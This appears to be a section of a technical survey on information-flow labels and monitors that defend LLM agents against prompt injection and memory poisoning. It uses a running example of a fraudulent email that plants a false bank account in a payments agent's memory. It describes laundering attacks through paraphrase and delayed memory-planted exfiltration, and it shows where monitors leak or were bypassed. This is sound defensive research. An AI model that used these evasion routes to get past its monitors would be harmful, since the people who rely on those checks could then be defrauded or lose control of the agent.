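2. It looks for untrusted entries, among those the agent retrieved, that push for this value. If there are none, it allows the action.
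3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted sources that support the value. If there are at least two, it allows the action.
4. If there are fewer, it looks for an unused user approval for exactly this action. If it finds one, it marks the approval as used and allows the action.
5. Otherwise, it refuses.

Suppose the payments agent proposes paying M3's account. The registry lists a different number, so the monitor blocks the payment unless the user approves it. If the vendor really has changed banks, the payment can go ahead once the registry lists the new number and the bank confirms it.

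This rule has the awkward side effect of letting a stranger force the company to confirm a routine payment, though not redirect it. If the stranger sends an email that repeats the registry's correct number, the email also counts as an untrusted entry supporting that number, and the registry is only one source.

The second step also depends on tracing the value to an entry. Louck acknowledges that an agent might piece together an account number from fragments in several entries, which the monitor could miss. As written, this step would also allow a number the model invented.

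### The three theorems

Louck states three theorems about a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. The security condition prohibits any untrusted entry from authorising a consequential action without elevation or fresh user approval.

1. **Insufficiency:** A gate that decides from content, or from links derived from content, is malleable and can violate the condition.
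2. **Necessity:** Without origin binding at the time of writing, the model can reach a state that violates the condition.
3. **Sufficiency:** A gate with origin binding and elevation is non-malleable and meets the condition in all 3,270 reachable states.

TLC, a program that explores every state of such a model, checked these results. For the first theorem, it found a three-step violation in which an agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. The theorem only makes sense for gates that let useful content through, because a gate that refuses everything is a trivial case of deciding from content, and nobody can launder anything past it.

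Fei and colleagues prove a more precise limit. Suppose a system sees only text, with no record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A),

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart they are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a fraudulent bank notice matches genuine ones in format and typical values, and nothing else in the text differs, the distance is zero. The system must then accept both equally often, and a better model or prompt won't help.

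Louck's second theorem shows that this design fails without origin binding, but not that every other design would fail without it. The result is therefore narrower than the word "necessity" suggests.

The 3,270 states also don't cover cases with more entries or sessions. Louck addresses this with an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves. TLC started from every state in the small model that satisfies the invariant, including those the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks it.

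Louck extends the result to any size partly by hand, checking each kind of step and finding that none depends on the number of slots or sessions. Writing fills only empty slots, and paraphrasing changes only text and links that the gate never reads. Elevation requires two trusted sources, and acting requires the security condition itself. The reasoning is convincing, but Louck leaves a full machine-checked proof for future work. It also shows that the result follows largely from the definitions, since the gate tests the same condition that the theorem says it satisfies, so in practice the guarantee depends mostly on whether the labels are right.

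### How well the construction works

Louck tested five approaches on eight models from six companies, using tasks in areas such as payroll and healthcare. The results below are averages across the models.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust scores based on content | 0% | 68% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that cover a single session | 84% | 68% |
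| Louck's monitor | 0% | 0% |

The direct attack and the laundering methods each had 192 runs and no successes, so the true success rate for each could still be as high as about 2%. The monitor also allowed every legitimate action that had enough support. In a separate test, removing elevation kept successful attacks at zero but cut task completion from 96% to 77%.

The competing defences were simplified rules rather than complete products. The single-session rule, for example, stands in for systems such as FIDES and assumes that everything already in memory is clean, so it could do no better than no defence. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the theory than for how real systems rank.

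The results also assume that every channel is authentic and every origin label is correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the monitor will still label its output as trusted. Requiring two sources limits the damage. In Louck's tests, no attacks got through when one source was compromised, but 67% did when two independent sources were. When the two compromised sources shared an upstream provider, the same share got through if the monitor counted them separately, but none did if it counted them as one.

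In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that Louck's monitor caused much greater memory loss when they tested it on a public benchmark alongside a competing system of their own. In the monitor's strict setting, 0.5% to 2.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. But agents could recall at most 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked them to remember, compared with at least 71.5% without a defence. Most of these requests came with outside material, and the strict setting withholds everything derived from it.

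With a looser setting that checked only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks succeeded. However, this benchmark counts both misleading answers and harmful actions as successful attacks, and Louck's monitor is only meant to prevent harmful actions.

### Entries with mixed sources

One way to lose less is to label individual claims instead of whole entries. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, do this with a non-amplification rule, under which summarising may preserve information but may not increase its authority. For a claim q in a memory entry,

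authority(q) ≤ min { authority(o) : o supports q },

where each o is an observation such as an email or a tool's reply. The only exception is a recorded approval for the same user, target and kind of action.

Suppose M4 reads "The registry lists account A, and an email proposes account B." Louck's rule makes the whole entry untrusted because M3 contributed to it. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, the claim about A can keep the registry's level, while the claim about B gets the email's. This keeps more of the entry usable, but the analyst read the email before writing either claim, so the email could, for example, have led it to leave out a warning about A. Xu and colleagues match exact values, such as account numbers, against the monitor's records and use the least trusted source when the match is unclear. This check would catch a swapped number but not a missing warning. Li and colleagues also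 label individual claims, but give each one the lowest authority of anything the model could see when it extracted the claim.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model could preserve the origin of information by mentioning it in the summary. With memories written by Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, attacks succeeded in 86.7% of synthetic cases, and in 96.7% when the model was asked to mention sources in its summaries. A gate that read the platform's own records reduced the success rate to zero and still allowed the actions that users had confirmed.

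When the researchers deleted 20% of the origin records, this gate became stricter. No attacks succeeded, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, the gate became unsafe, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

The two policies treat the entries in the payments store differently.

| Entry | Channel | Louck | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
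| M1, the registry's account number | Authenticated registry | May drive a payment | Trusted tool, so the user must confirm a payment |
| M2, the payment limit | User's login | May drive an action | User history, or user-confirmed if the interface recorded a confirmation |
| M3, the email's account number | Inbound email | Needs two independent trusted sources or the user's approval | External, so the user must confirm a payment |
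| M6, the office address | User's login, through the monitored editing screen | May drive an action | Same as M2 |

The main practical difference is how they handle M1. Louck's monitor can allow automatic payment to the account listed in the registry, while Xu and colleagues' policy requires the user to confirm every payment. Confirmation gives the company a chance to catch a mistake in the registry, but somebody has to check each transfer.

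## Carrying labels through the model and deciding each write

M1 and M3 get their labels on arrival, based on where they came from. M4 is harder to label because a language model wrote it after reading both, and the monitor cannot observe how the model used them.

### Why an output takes the label of its whole context

In an ordinary program, each operation has known inputs. If a line computes c = a + b, then c depends only on a and b, so a tracking tool can apply a fixed rule. But a language model computes each word of its output from all the words before it. Any sentence in the context may have affected any part of the output, and no current method can prove that a particular sentence had no effect.

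Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore give an output the combined label of everything in the context, including the tool descriptions:

label(output) = label(m₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(mₖ),

where m₁, …, mₖ are the pieces of text in the context. If the output is a tool call, the tool's result takes the label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Everything the tool may write to takes that label too.

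If the inputs are labeled correctly, this rule never gives an output too high a label. But under this rule, once the payments agent has read M4, it cannot make any payment, even to the registry's account. Designers have tried several ways to make labels more precise, and each adds an assumption.

### One label per session or one per entry

A single label for a whole session would soon make most of its memories unusable, so *AgentKernel* labels each memory separately. It splits the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memories and identifies which segments support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label whose segments support the memory nearly as well. A user's preference for PDF invoices can stay trusted even if the agent read a web page in the same session.

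The label's accuracy depends on how well the text is split into segments. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundary between segments, so that a memory drawn partly from a web page seems to come from the user. The entry then gets too high a label, which can't happen with a correct session label. *AgentKernel* accepts this risk and relies on separate limits on what tools may do. Even perfect segmentation wouldn't fix the weakness of Xu and colleagues' claim labels, which is that text can influence an entry without supporting anything in it.

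### Hiding values from the model

FIDES, the design behind the enforcement module in Microsoft's Agent Framework, is meant to keep data out of the model's context when the data's label is more restrictive than the context's. When a tool returns such data, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the value just before the call. Because the model has not seen the value, the context's label doesn't change.

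The monitor can now check the decision and the value separately. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest vendor email to a colleague. The agent fetches the email, receives a name such as "email_0" and passes that name to the sending tool. The agent chose the tool and recipient in a trusted context, and only the message body is untrusted. A policy can allow this email while requiring that the account number in a transfer also be trusted.

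If the task requires a summary of the email, FIDES gives the variable to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the summary in another variable. An attacker may be able to make the summary wrong, but the quarantined model cannot act on any instructions in the email.

Some tasks need a decision that depends on the data, such as opening a ticket only if the email announces a new bank account. The main model can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and read the answer. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject an untrusted sentence. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, but an attacker may still control the answer. Ten such questions can give an attacker ten bits of influence, though a fraudster may need to control only the answer to "Has the vendor changed banks?"

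Hiding values also leaves some flows unlabelled. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which prevents hidden data from being copied to a forbidden place but does not stop an observer from inferring things about that data from the agent's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would essentially forbid the agent from using a tool that writes to public places after any tool that may read secrets. Integrity has a similar gap. If the operator labels an inbox listing as trusted and only the emails as untrusted, a stranger who sends three emails instead of one changes how many variables the model sees, and perhaps what it does next.

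FIDES was tested in 2025 on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in four simulated environments. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES because the model could still open untrusted variables. With checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, so hiding values mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under the checks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

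| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools even in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 to 16 percentage points. The test used nearly ideal labels, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it.

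One banking task asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction's subject line, so the model judged by the amount alone and changed the password. The change complied with the policy because the model had used only trusted fields, but a trusted context does not guarantee that an agent has the facts it needs.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

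CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), fixes the steps before the agent reads any untrusted data. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into code. A quarantined model interprets untrusted text while the code runs but cannot change the code. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that uses this record.

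An email can't add a step to such a plan, but it can supply a value. If the user asks the agent to pay the invoice in the inbox, the plan is to read the account number and send the money there. If the invoice is fake, the money goes to a fraudster. Only a correctly written policy on the payment tool can prevent this. CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that a model can write the plan in advance. Stanley, Verma and colleagues point out in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) that such an agent cannot inspect an intermediate result and adapt.

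Branches in a plan create the implicit flows that Denning described. In "if the email mentions a new bank, store 'hold', otherwise store 'pay'", the email determines which word the agent stores, even though both words come from the trusted plan. Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, handles this with a label for the current position in the plan, written pc. On entering a branch or loop, it computes

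pc′ = pc ⊕ label(condition),

and each step inside combines pc′ with the labels of its inputs. SPA checks both branches before any tool runs and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule. The planner gets no second attempt, since feedback from the checker could lead it to an unsafe plan that happens to pass.

SPA also carries labels from one request to the next. It stores each result's value and label along with a description that the planner wrote before the tool ran. A later planner receives only the description, so it can reuse "Monday's invoice" without reading the invoice. When the plan retrieves the value, SPA restores its label.

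In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded when SPA fixed the plan but did not check labels, and none succeeded with label checks. But the checks cut completion of ordinary tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because SPA rejected plans that passed outside data to tools requiring trusted input. In a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, the checks cut completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

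On these figures, labeling adds little security and has large drawbacks. But the attacks mostly inject instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark only weakly tests delayed attacks through memory, such as a false account number that an agent stores one day and uses on another.

### Testing which inputs mattered

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, let the model read everything and then test whether it needed to. Their method works as follows:

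1. Run the model on a request x with all the documents C, producing an output y.
2. Choose a less restrictive label L′ and remove the documents it does not cover, leaving C′.
3. Measure how well the model predicts y with each set of documents. Accept L′ if U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ, where U is the prediction score and λ is the largest acceptable drop.
4. Run the model again on x and C′ alone, and return the new output with the label L′.

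Rerunning the model as the last step protects the label from errors in the estimate. An attacker may mislead the test, but the new output cannot draw on documents the model no longer has, so a mistake makes the answer worse but leaves the label correct. *AgentKernel* searches for labels with a similar tolerance, but its published procedure has no rerun, so a mistake can produce a wrong label.

In the payments store, the monitor could rerun the payments agent with M1 and M2 but without M4. If the new plan still pays the registry's account, the plan is trusted and the payment can proceed. The request must also be clean, because if the agent wrote its search query after reading M3, removing M3 from the documents does not remove M3's influence on the query.

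With Llama 2 models, the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of the questions in a synthetic test. Asking the model to name the documents that influenced its output worked at most 13% of the time. On a set of news articles, the method found a better label in up to 57% of the cases where one was possible, but about 23% of those improvements left out an article that the answer needed.

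The extra model runs increase compute use. Two trust levels require few extra runs, but in the worst case the number grows exponentially with the number of documents. An attacker can also plant distracting text that stops the label from improving. Untrusted text can therefore affect whether a trusted answer appears, but not what that answer contains.

### Following data through outside services

An agent may send data to an outside service and get it back days later. Costa and colleagues' rule would label the service's storage, but a monitor cannot attach labels inside another company's server. Stanley and colleagues' system, GAAP, instead keeps a disclosure log of the private data the agent has sent to each service. When the service replies, in the same task or a later one, GAAP gives the reply the labels of the private data it may contain. If an agent gives an airline a passport number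 at check-in and fetches a booking confirmation from the airline the next week, GAAP gives the confirmation the passport number's label.

By default, GAAP assumes that a service may return anything it has received. Annotations can narrow this assumption, for example by specifying that a food-ordering service may repeat an order but never a password. A wrong annotation can remove a label that the reply needs. The log also omits data that the user uploads by hand, so GAAP labels each reply with the call that produced it and can still ask the user before passing the reply on.

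GAAP protects secrecy but not integrity, though a similar log could help with integrity. Louck's monitor catches a trusted tool that repeats M3's account number in the same call. If the monitor also logged which services had received untrusted text, it could catch the number when it came back on another day.

### Deciding each write

When an agent proposes a write, the gate needs three labels. The decision label c covers the context in which the agent chose to write. The value label v covers any hidden values it passed along. The target label e is the existing entry's label or, for a new entry, the least restrictive label (trusted, readable by anyone). The gate then takes these steps:

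1. Combine the decision and value labels: n = c ⊕ v.
2. If the target already exists, check that information may flow from c to e. This requires the context to be at least as trusted as the target, and everyone who may read the target to be allowed to read the context. If the check fails, go to step 5.
3. If the target has a fixed label, check that information may flow from n to that label. If so, **commit** the write. If not, go to step 5.
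4. If the target's label can change, compute e ⊕ n. If this equals e, **commit** the write. Otherwise, **commit at the lower label** e ⊕ n.
5. If the policy names somebody who may approve the change, **hold** it for that person. Otherwise, **refuse** it.

A lower label here means less trust, fewer readers or both. Step 4 includes the old label because an agent may change one line of an entry and keep the rest. While the gate holds a write, other agents still see the old entry.

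Overwriting, deleting and renaming all count as writes. A deletion has no new contents to label, but it must still pass the check in step 2. A rename affects both the old name and the new one. Renaming M3 to "verified account" would leave its text unchanged, but any agent that looked up the new name would receive the email's number. In Flowsh, the command shell by Kim and colleagues, a file's label belongs to the stored file rather than its name, so renaming the file cannot remove it. Flowsh also labels the list of names in a folder, because a program can learn from the list which files exist.

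Flowsh keeps file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes. If the policy blocks any of them, the user approves or rejects the whole set. If only some of the changes were applied, a command that renamed a file and updated a settings file to match could leave the settings pointing to a file that no longer existed.

Holding writes for approval works only if people consider the requests carefully. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. On office-style tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a loosely configured sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee was safe, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

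### Why changing a label can carry information

Step 2 is stricter than the variant that Biba rejected, in which the gate would let an untrusted agent overwrite a trusted entry and would then lower the entry's label. Besides the problems Biba raised, that variant would let the untrusted text determine whether the label changed.

Suppose the store has two trusted entries, F and G, both containing "no". The analyst, who has read M3, changes F to "yes" only if the email contains a certain phrase. Then an agent with a clean context follows a fixed instruction: "If F is 'no', set G to 'yes'."

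| | The email contains the phrase | The email does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| F after the analyst's turn | "yes", untrusted | "no", trusted |
| The clean agent | Reads F, becomes untrusted and does nothing | Reads F, stays trusted and sets G to "yes" |
| G at the end | "no", trusted | "yes", trusted |

G is trusted in both cases, but the email determined its value. Labelling each write correctly does not prevent this, because when the phrase is missing, the absence of a write by the analyst conveys the information.

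Austin and Flanagan (2009) addressed this problem with the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which stops a program that is about to change a public variable based on secret data. The equivalent rule for integrity is that an untrusted decision may not change a trusted entry, even if the entry would lose its trusted label. Step 2 enforces this rule. The analyst cannot change F, so F stays "no" and G becomes "yes" whatever the email contains.

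The rule restricts the decision to write, not the value written, so a clean agent may follow a user's instruction to replace an entry with the contents of an email it has not read. The entry's label then falls regardless of what the email contains, so the label change reveals nothing about the contents.

The rule also blocks harmless writes, such as the analyst correcting a typo in a trusted entry. In later work, Austin and Flanagan allowed some of these writes but marked the variable and stopped any program that later based a decision on it. This approach is less useful for a language model, because anything in its context may affect its decisions.

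Flowsh does not enforce the rule for every file. Its example configuration lets an untrusted command change a trusted file in the working folder, and the change lowers the file's label. This prevents the changed file from passing as trusted, but the trick with F and G would still work.

New entries raise a related problem, because the email may have influenced whether the analyst created M4 at all. The gate can leave untrusted entries out of a clean agent's search results or label the results as untrusted.

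### The payments store under these rules

Suppose each agent starts with a clean context and then reads everything directly. Anyone may read M1, only staff may read M2, and staff and the sender may read the email. The policy lets the user approve held changes and payments.

| Step | What the agent reads | Label before | Label after | Writes allowed | Held for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | The researcher reads the email | Trusted, anyone | Untrusted, staff and sender | M3, at the lower label | Changes to M1 or M2, and any payment |
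| 184 | The analyst reads M1 and M3 | Trusted, anyone | Untrusted, staff and sender | M4, at the lower label | Changes to M1 or M2, and any payment |
| 190 | The payments agent reads M2 and M4 | Trusted, anyone | Untrusted, staff | M5, at the lower label | Changes to M1 or M2, and any payment |

The payments agent could have paid the registry's account before it read M4. With hidden variables, it could read M1 and M2 but see only a variable name in place of M4's contents. Its context would remain trusted, so it could still pay the account in M1 within the limit in M2. The gate would hold a payment to an account number taken from M4, because that number is untrusted.

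The labels also affect the email at step 195. Kim and colleagues describe a policy that lets an agent send data if the agent's context is trusted or the recipient may read the data. Under this policy, the analyst could reply to the address that sent M3, but the payments agent could not because it has read the payment limit.

### How labels spread through a group of agents

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation with no language model to study how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce label creep. The simulation represented each task as a set of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others, and divided the calls among the agents. Certain calls introduced a restrictive label, and any agent that received or forwarded labelled information kept that label for the rest of the task.

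The main comparison used five working agents and 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. The researchers measured loss as the share of calls that introduced the restrictive label or ran under it. Excess loss is the difference between a network's loss and that of an ideal network, which had direct links between exactly the agents that needed each other's results.

When four calls introduced the label, excess loss was about 3 percentage points for a ring, 4 for a hierarchy and 5 for a star, in which a central agent routes messages. A mesh, which links every agent to every other, matched the ideal network.

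Across nine networks, the rank correlation between density (the share of possible links that exist) and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always had lower loss. This result partly follows from the assumptions, since agents that forward information take on its label and a denser network needs less forwarding.

Adding agents reduced loss, since each agent's separate context limits how far a label can spread. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also reduced loss. But more agents mean more links to monitor. A mesh of five agents has 10 links, and one of 20 has 190.

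Some loss remained even in the ideal network, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent it and systems also need safe ways to relax labels. They count calls made under a restrictive label, whether or not a monitor would block them, so their measure does not show how many tasks would fail. For the payments company, the results favour having one agent handle inbound email and letting the others read entries directly from the store instead of through a coordinator.

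## Stating noninterference and proving it

The gate in the payments store uses labels to decide whether to allow each write, but the company wants to know whether the stranger who sent M3 can change which payments it makes. Noninterference rules this out. SRI, the research institute where the theory began, defines part A of a system as not interfering with part B if nothing A does can influence the outputs that B later observes. Here A is the email's sender, and B is anyone who relies on the company's trusted entries and payments.

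### Deleting an input or changing its content

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) says that one user influences another if deleting the first user's commands changes the outputs the second sees. It models a system as a machine that moves between states and produces outputs. Purdue University's *Noninterference* lecture slides note that the paper keeps this model separate from the policy it has to satisfy.

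Take any list of inputs I, and let purge(I) be the same list without the inputs under suspicion. If out(I) stands for the protected outputs, the system is noninterfering when

out(I) = out(purge(I)) for every I.

The two-run version keeps every input and varies the content. Write I ≈ J if two lists have the same events in the same order and differ only in what the suspect inputs contain. The requirement is then

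I ≈ J implies out(I) = out(J).

Secrecy and integrity apply this pattern to different inputs and outputs. For a fixed order of events, let in_r be the inputs that person r may read and out_r the outputs that r observes, and let in_tr and out_tr be the trusted inputs and outputs.

| | In symbols | In the payments store |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | in_r(I) = in_r(J) implies out_r(I) = out_r(J) | The vendor receives the same emails whatever payment limit M2 contains |
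| Integrity | in_tr(I) = in_tr(J) implies out_tr(I) = out_tr(J) | The company makes the same payments whatever M3 contains |

A system that passes the deletion test also passes the two-run test. If I ≈ J, then purging removes every difference between them, so purge(I) = purge(J). Therefore out(I) = out(purge(I)) = out(purge(J)) = out(J).

The reverse is false. Suppose the payments agent reads M3 just before a routine payment to the account in M1. Reading it lowers the agent's label, so the gate holds the payment, whatever the email says. Changing the email's wording therefore changes nothing protected, but deleting the email does, because the payment would then have gone out.

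The low-water mark can therefore satisfy the two-run version while failing the deletion version. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* makes a related distinction between noninterference, which concerns whether actions are observable, and nonleakage. The deletion version is also a natural standard for recovery, since it describes the store the company would have had without the email.

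### Why one run is not enough

No test on single runs can define noninterference. Suppose one did, so that a system was noninterfering exactly when each of its runs passed. Assume also that every email names account A or account B.

Suppose one system always pays account A and another always pays account B. Both ignore the email, so all their runs pass, including the run where the email names A and the first system pays A, and the run where the email names B and the second system pays B. A third system pays whichever account the email names. Those are the only two kinds of run it has, so it also passes, even though the email determines which account it pays.

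Noninterference is a requirement on a whole set of runs, which Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a hyperproperty. A monitor checks only one run at a time, so it has to enforce a stricter rule on each run, such as the low-water mark. That rule also blocks some harmless runs, including the one in which the agent would have made the payment to M1's account whatever the email contained.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a design for agent memory, applies this point to Louck's monitor. Louck's invariants concern single runs, so checking them on a larger model would not establish a two-run property. A model checker can establish one by treating two copies of the system, running side by side, as one system and checking an ordinary property of the pair.

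Single-run rules can still be demanding. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires an agent to attach a machine-checkable proof to every tool call, showing that the call complies with a contract. The contract in its travel example limits spending to 2,000 euros and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A call without a valid proof does not run, so the limits hold even if the agent is malicious. But a planted message could influence which of the acceptable hotels the agent books, because every such booking complies with the contract.

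### A proof for a small monitor

If the gate decides using only labels, it makes the same decisions in any two runs with the same labels. The proof then only has to show that differences in untrusted text stay in untrusted places, whatever the email says and however a model might react to it.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out conditions that reduce a claim about whole runs to checks on single steps. The method is known as unwinding. It works on the following simplified payments store:

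- Every slot in the store has a fixed label, trusted or untrusted.
- The user's typed input goes into trusted slots, and emails go into untrusted ones.
- The payments agent reads only trusted slots, and the gate saves its output in trusted slots.
- The analyst reads everything, and the gate saves its output in untrusted slots.
- Each agent starts each turn with an empty context. Its output depends only on the text it reads and on a random draw from its own numbered list.

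The protected outputs are the contents of the trusted slots, including payment orders. The suspect events are emails and the analyst's turns. Call two states equivalent, written s ~ t, if their trusted slots have the same contents and the payments agent has taken the same number of turns. Let step(s, e) be the state that follows s after event e. The three conditions are:

1. **Output consistency:** If s ~ t, the protected outputs are the same. This holds because those outputs are the trusted slots.
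2. **Step consistency:** If s ~ t, then step(s, e) ~ step(t, e) for every event e. When the user types something, the same text enters the same slot in both states. When the payments agent takes a turn, it reads the same text and uses the same draw, so it writes the same output. Emails and the analyst's turns change no trusted slot.
3. **Local respect:** If e is a suspect event, then s ~ step(s, e). This holds because suspect events write only to untrusted slots.

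To prove the deletion version, we run the full list I and the shortened list purge(I) from the same starting state and go through I one event at a time. If the next event is not suspect, both runs process it, and step consistency keeps their states equivalent. If it is suspect, only the full run processes it, and local respect keeps the states equivalent. By induction, the final states are equivalent, so output consistency makes the protected outputs equal.

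The agents have separate lists of random draws because, with a shared list, deleting one of the analyst's turns would shift every later draw and might change what the payments agent writes.

In the next case, the payments agent follows the low-water-mark policy, keeping its context between turns and reading emails as they arrive. Once it has read one, the gate saves its output only in untrusted slots. Equivalent states must now also have the same agent label and, while that label is trusted, the same agent context.

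Local respect fails, because an email lowers the label and the state afterwards is not equivalent to the state before. A weaker condition holds in its place. If s ~ t, then for any two wordings x and y,

step(s, email x) ~ step(t, email y).

Either email makes the agent untrusted, and neither changes a trusted slot. The agent's contexts in the two runs may differ from then on, but the gate keeps its output out of trusted slots in both. Step consistency still holds for all other events, so two lists with I ≈ J lead to equivalent states, which proves the two-run version.

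Choosing the equivalence is the hard part of such a proof. Rushby shows that when permitted flows are transitive, as they are with these labels, every secure system satisfies the unwinding conditions for some equivalence. So if a proof attempt fails, either the prover chose the wrong equivalence or the system is not secure.

### What else must stay the same

The proof relies on the labels matching in both runs, but in a real system the labels may depend on the content they are supposed to control. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found this flaw in CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan before reading untrusted data. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when a program changes the variable, which allows the leak that the no-sensitive-upgrade rule prevents. For example, an unchanged variable could reveal whether an account balance is above a threshold.

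CaMeL has another leak outside its labelled code. When a policy check stops a program, an ordinary Python loop tries again. Whether the check stops the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Because CaMeL does not track labels through the loop, repeated attempts could reveal the whole secret.

Programs that test labels need care for the same reason. A program might check whether a value is public enough to send to a certain group. In Garby and colleagues' language, the result of that check carries the group's label, not the value's. Observers allowed to see data with the group's label can see the result, but they can't learn from it which of several hidden labels a value has, because every value hidden from them fails the check. The result is hidden from all other observers.

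The monitor's replies to an agent must also match. In PerMIT, an unsuccessful search returns the same kind of reference as a successful one, and a tool call returns the same acknowledgement whatever the tool produced. Trusted entries have their own sequence of identifiers, so an attacker can't shift the next identifier by adding untrusted entries.

### Trojan Hippo's policy

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack in which an email plants an instruction in an email assistant's memory. Many sessions later, the user mentions something private, such as their income, and the assistant sends it to the attacker.

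One of the defences they evaluate uses two labels, T for tainted and U for untainted. It has four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when the agent uses a tool that reads outside content or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new memory takes the session's current label.
4. In a tainted session, the monitor blocks every tool that sends data out.

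The theorem is that no sequence of attacker emails can cause a successful sending call in a session that has retrieved tainted memory. To prove it by contradiction, suppose the second session sends the data. That session must then be untainted, by rule 4. But the agent wrote the planted memory after reading an email, so rules 1 to 3 labeled the memory tainted. Retrieving it then tainted the second session, by rule 1.

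Das and colleagues call this a noninterference result, but the theorem limits what can happen in each run and does not compare runs. A version that compares two runs can fail under these rules. Many memory systems retrieve entries that resemble the user's message, so an email's wording affects whether a later search finds the memory it created. The wording could therefore determine whether a session becomes tainted and is blocked from sending email. The theft fails in either case, but the attacker has influenced whether the user can send email.

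The experiments used four kinds of memory, with 100 harmless sessions between the planting and the trigger. An automated search refined the attack emails against each combination of memory and defence. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Memory | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, with the policy | Average task success, no defence | Average task success, with the policy |
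|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list of facts | 85% | 0% | 74% | 51% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts automatically | 80% | 0% | 94% | 65% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| Recent conversation kept in context | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% |

The losses were uneven across the seven kinds of task included in the averages. The policy cut success to zero on two kinds, both of which required the agent to send email after reading the inbox, but barely affected most of the others.

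A simpler defence, which saves no memories from any session that has read email, let through at most 5% of attacks with nearly the same average task success. It blocked different work, because the agent could send replies but could not later recall what it had learned in those sessions. The better choice for a company depends on whether its agents' work relies more on sending replies or on recalling those sessions.

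Jiang and colleagues later ran the benchmark's own code for the policy with another model, GLM-5. Two of 20 attacks succeeded with the explicit list, and two of 20 with Mem0. Their audit found that the email search tool marked the session as tainted in one component, but the sending tool checked another, which had not been updated. The logs do not show whether planted memories triggered these sends. The theorem is still correct, but the code did not follow rule 1.

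### PerMIT's two theorems

In PerMIT, T marks text that the user typed, which is trusted, and U marks untrusted text. The two letters mean roughly the opposite in Trojan Hippo's policy.

Like FIDES, PerMIT gives the main model opaque references instead of untrusted text and uses a separate model, which has no tools, to search that text. Before releasing a value, a confirmation gate shows the user its exact content, and the user accepts or rejects it. Accepting it creates a new trusted copy and leaves the untrusted original unchanged.

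Under the first theorem, **Action Integrity**, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool in any run is either exactly what the user typed or a value the user confirmed in that exact form for that tool. The theorem assumes that labels reflect where data came from, stored entries never change, the gate displays the real value, and users intend the values they confirm.

A confirmation covers a value and a tool but not a whole transaction. If the user confirms M3's account number for transfers, the agent can use it again in a later transfer, for a different purpose, without asking.

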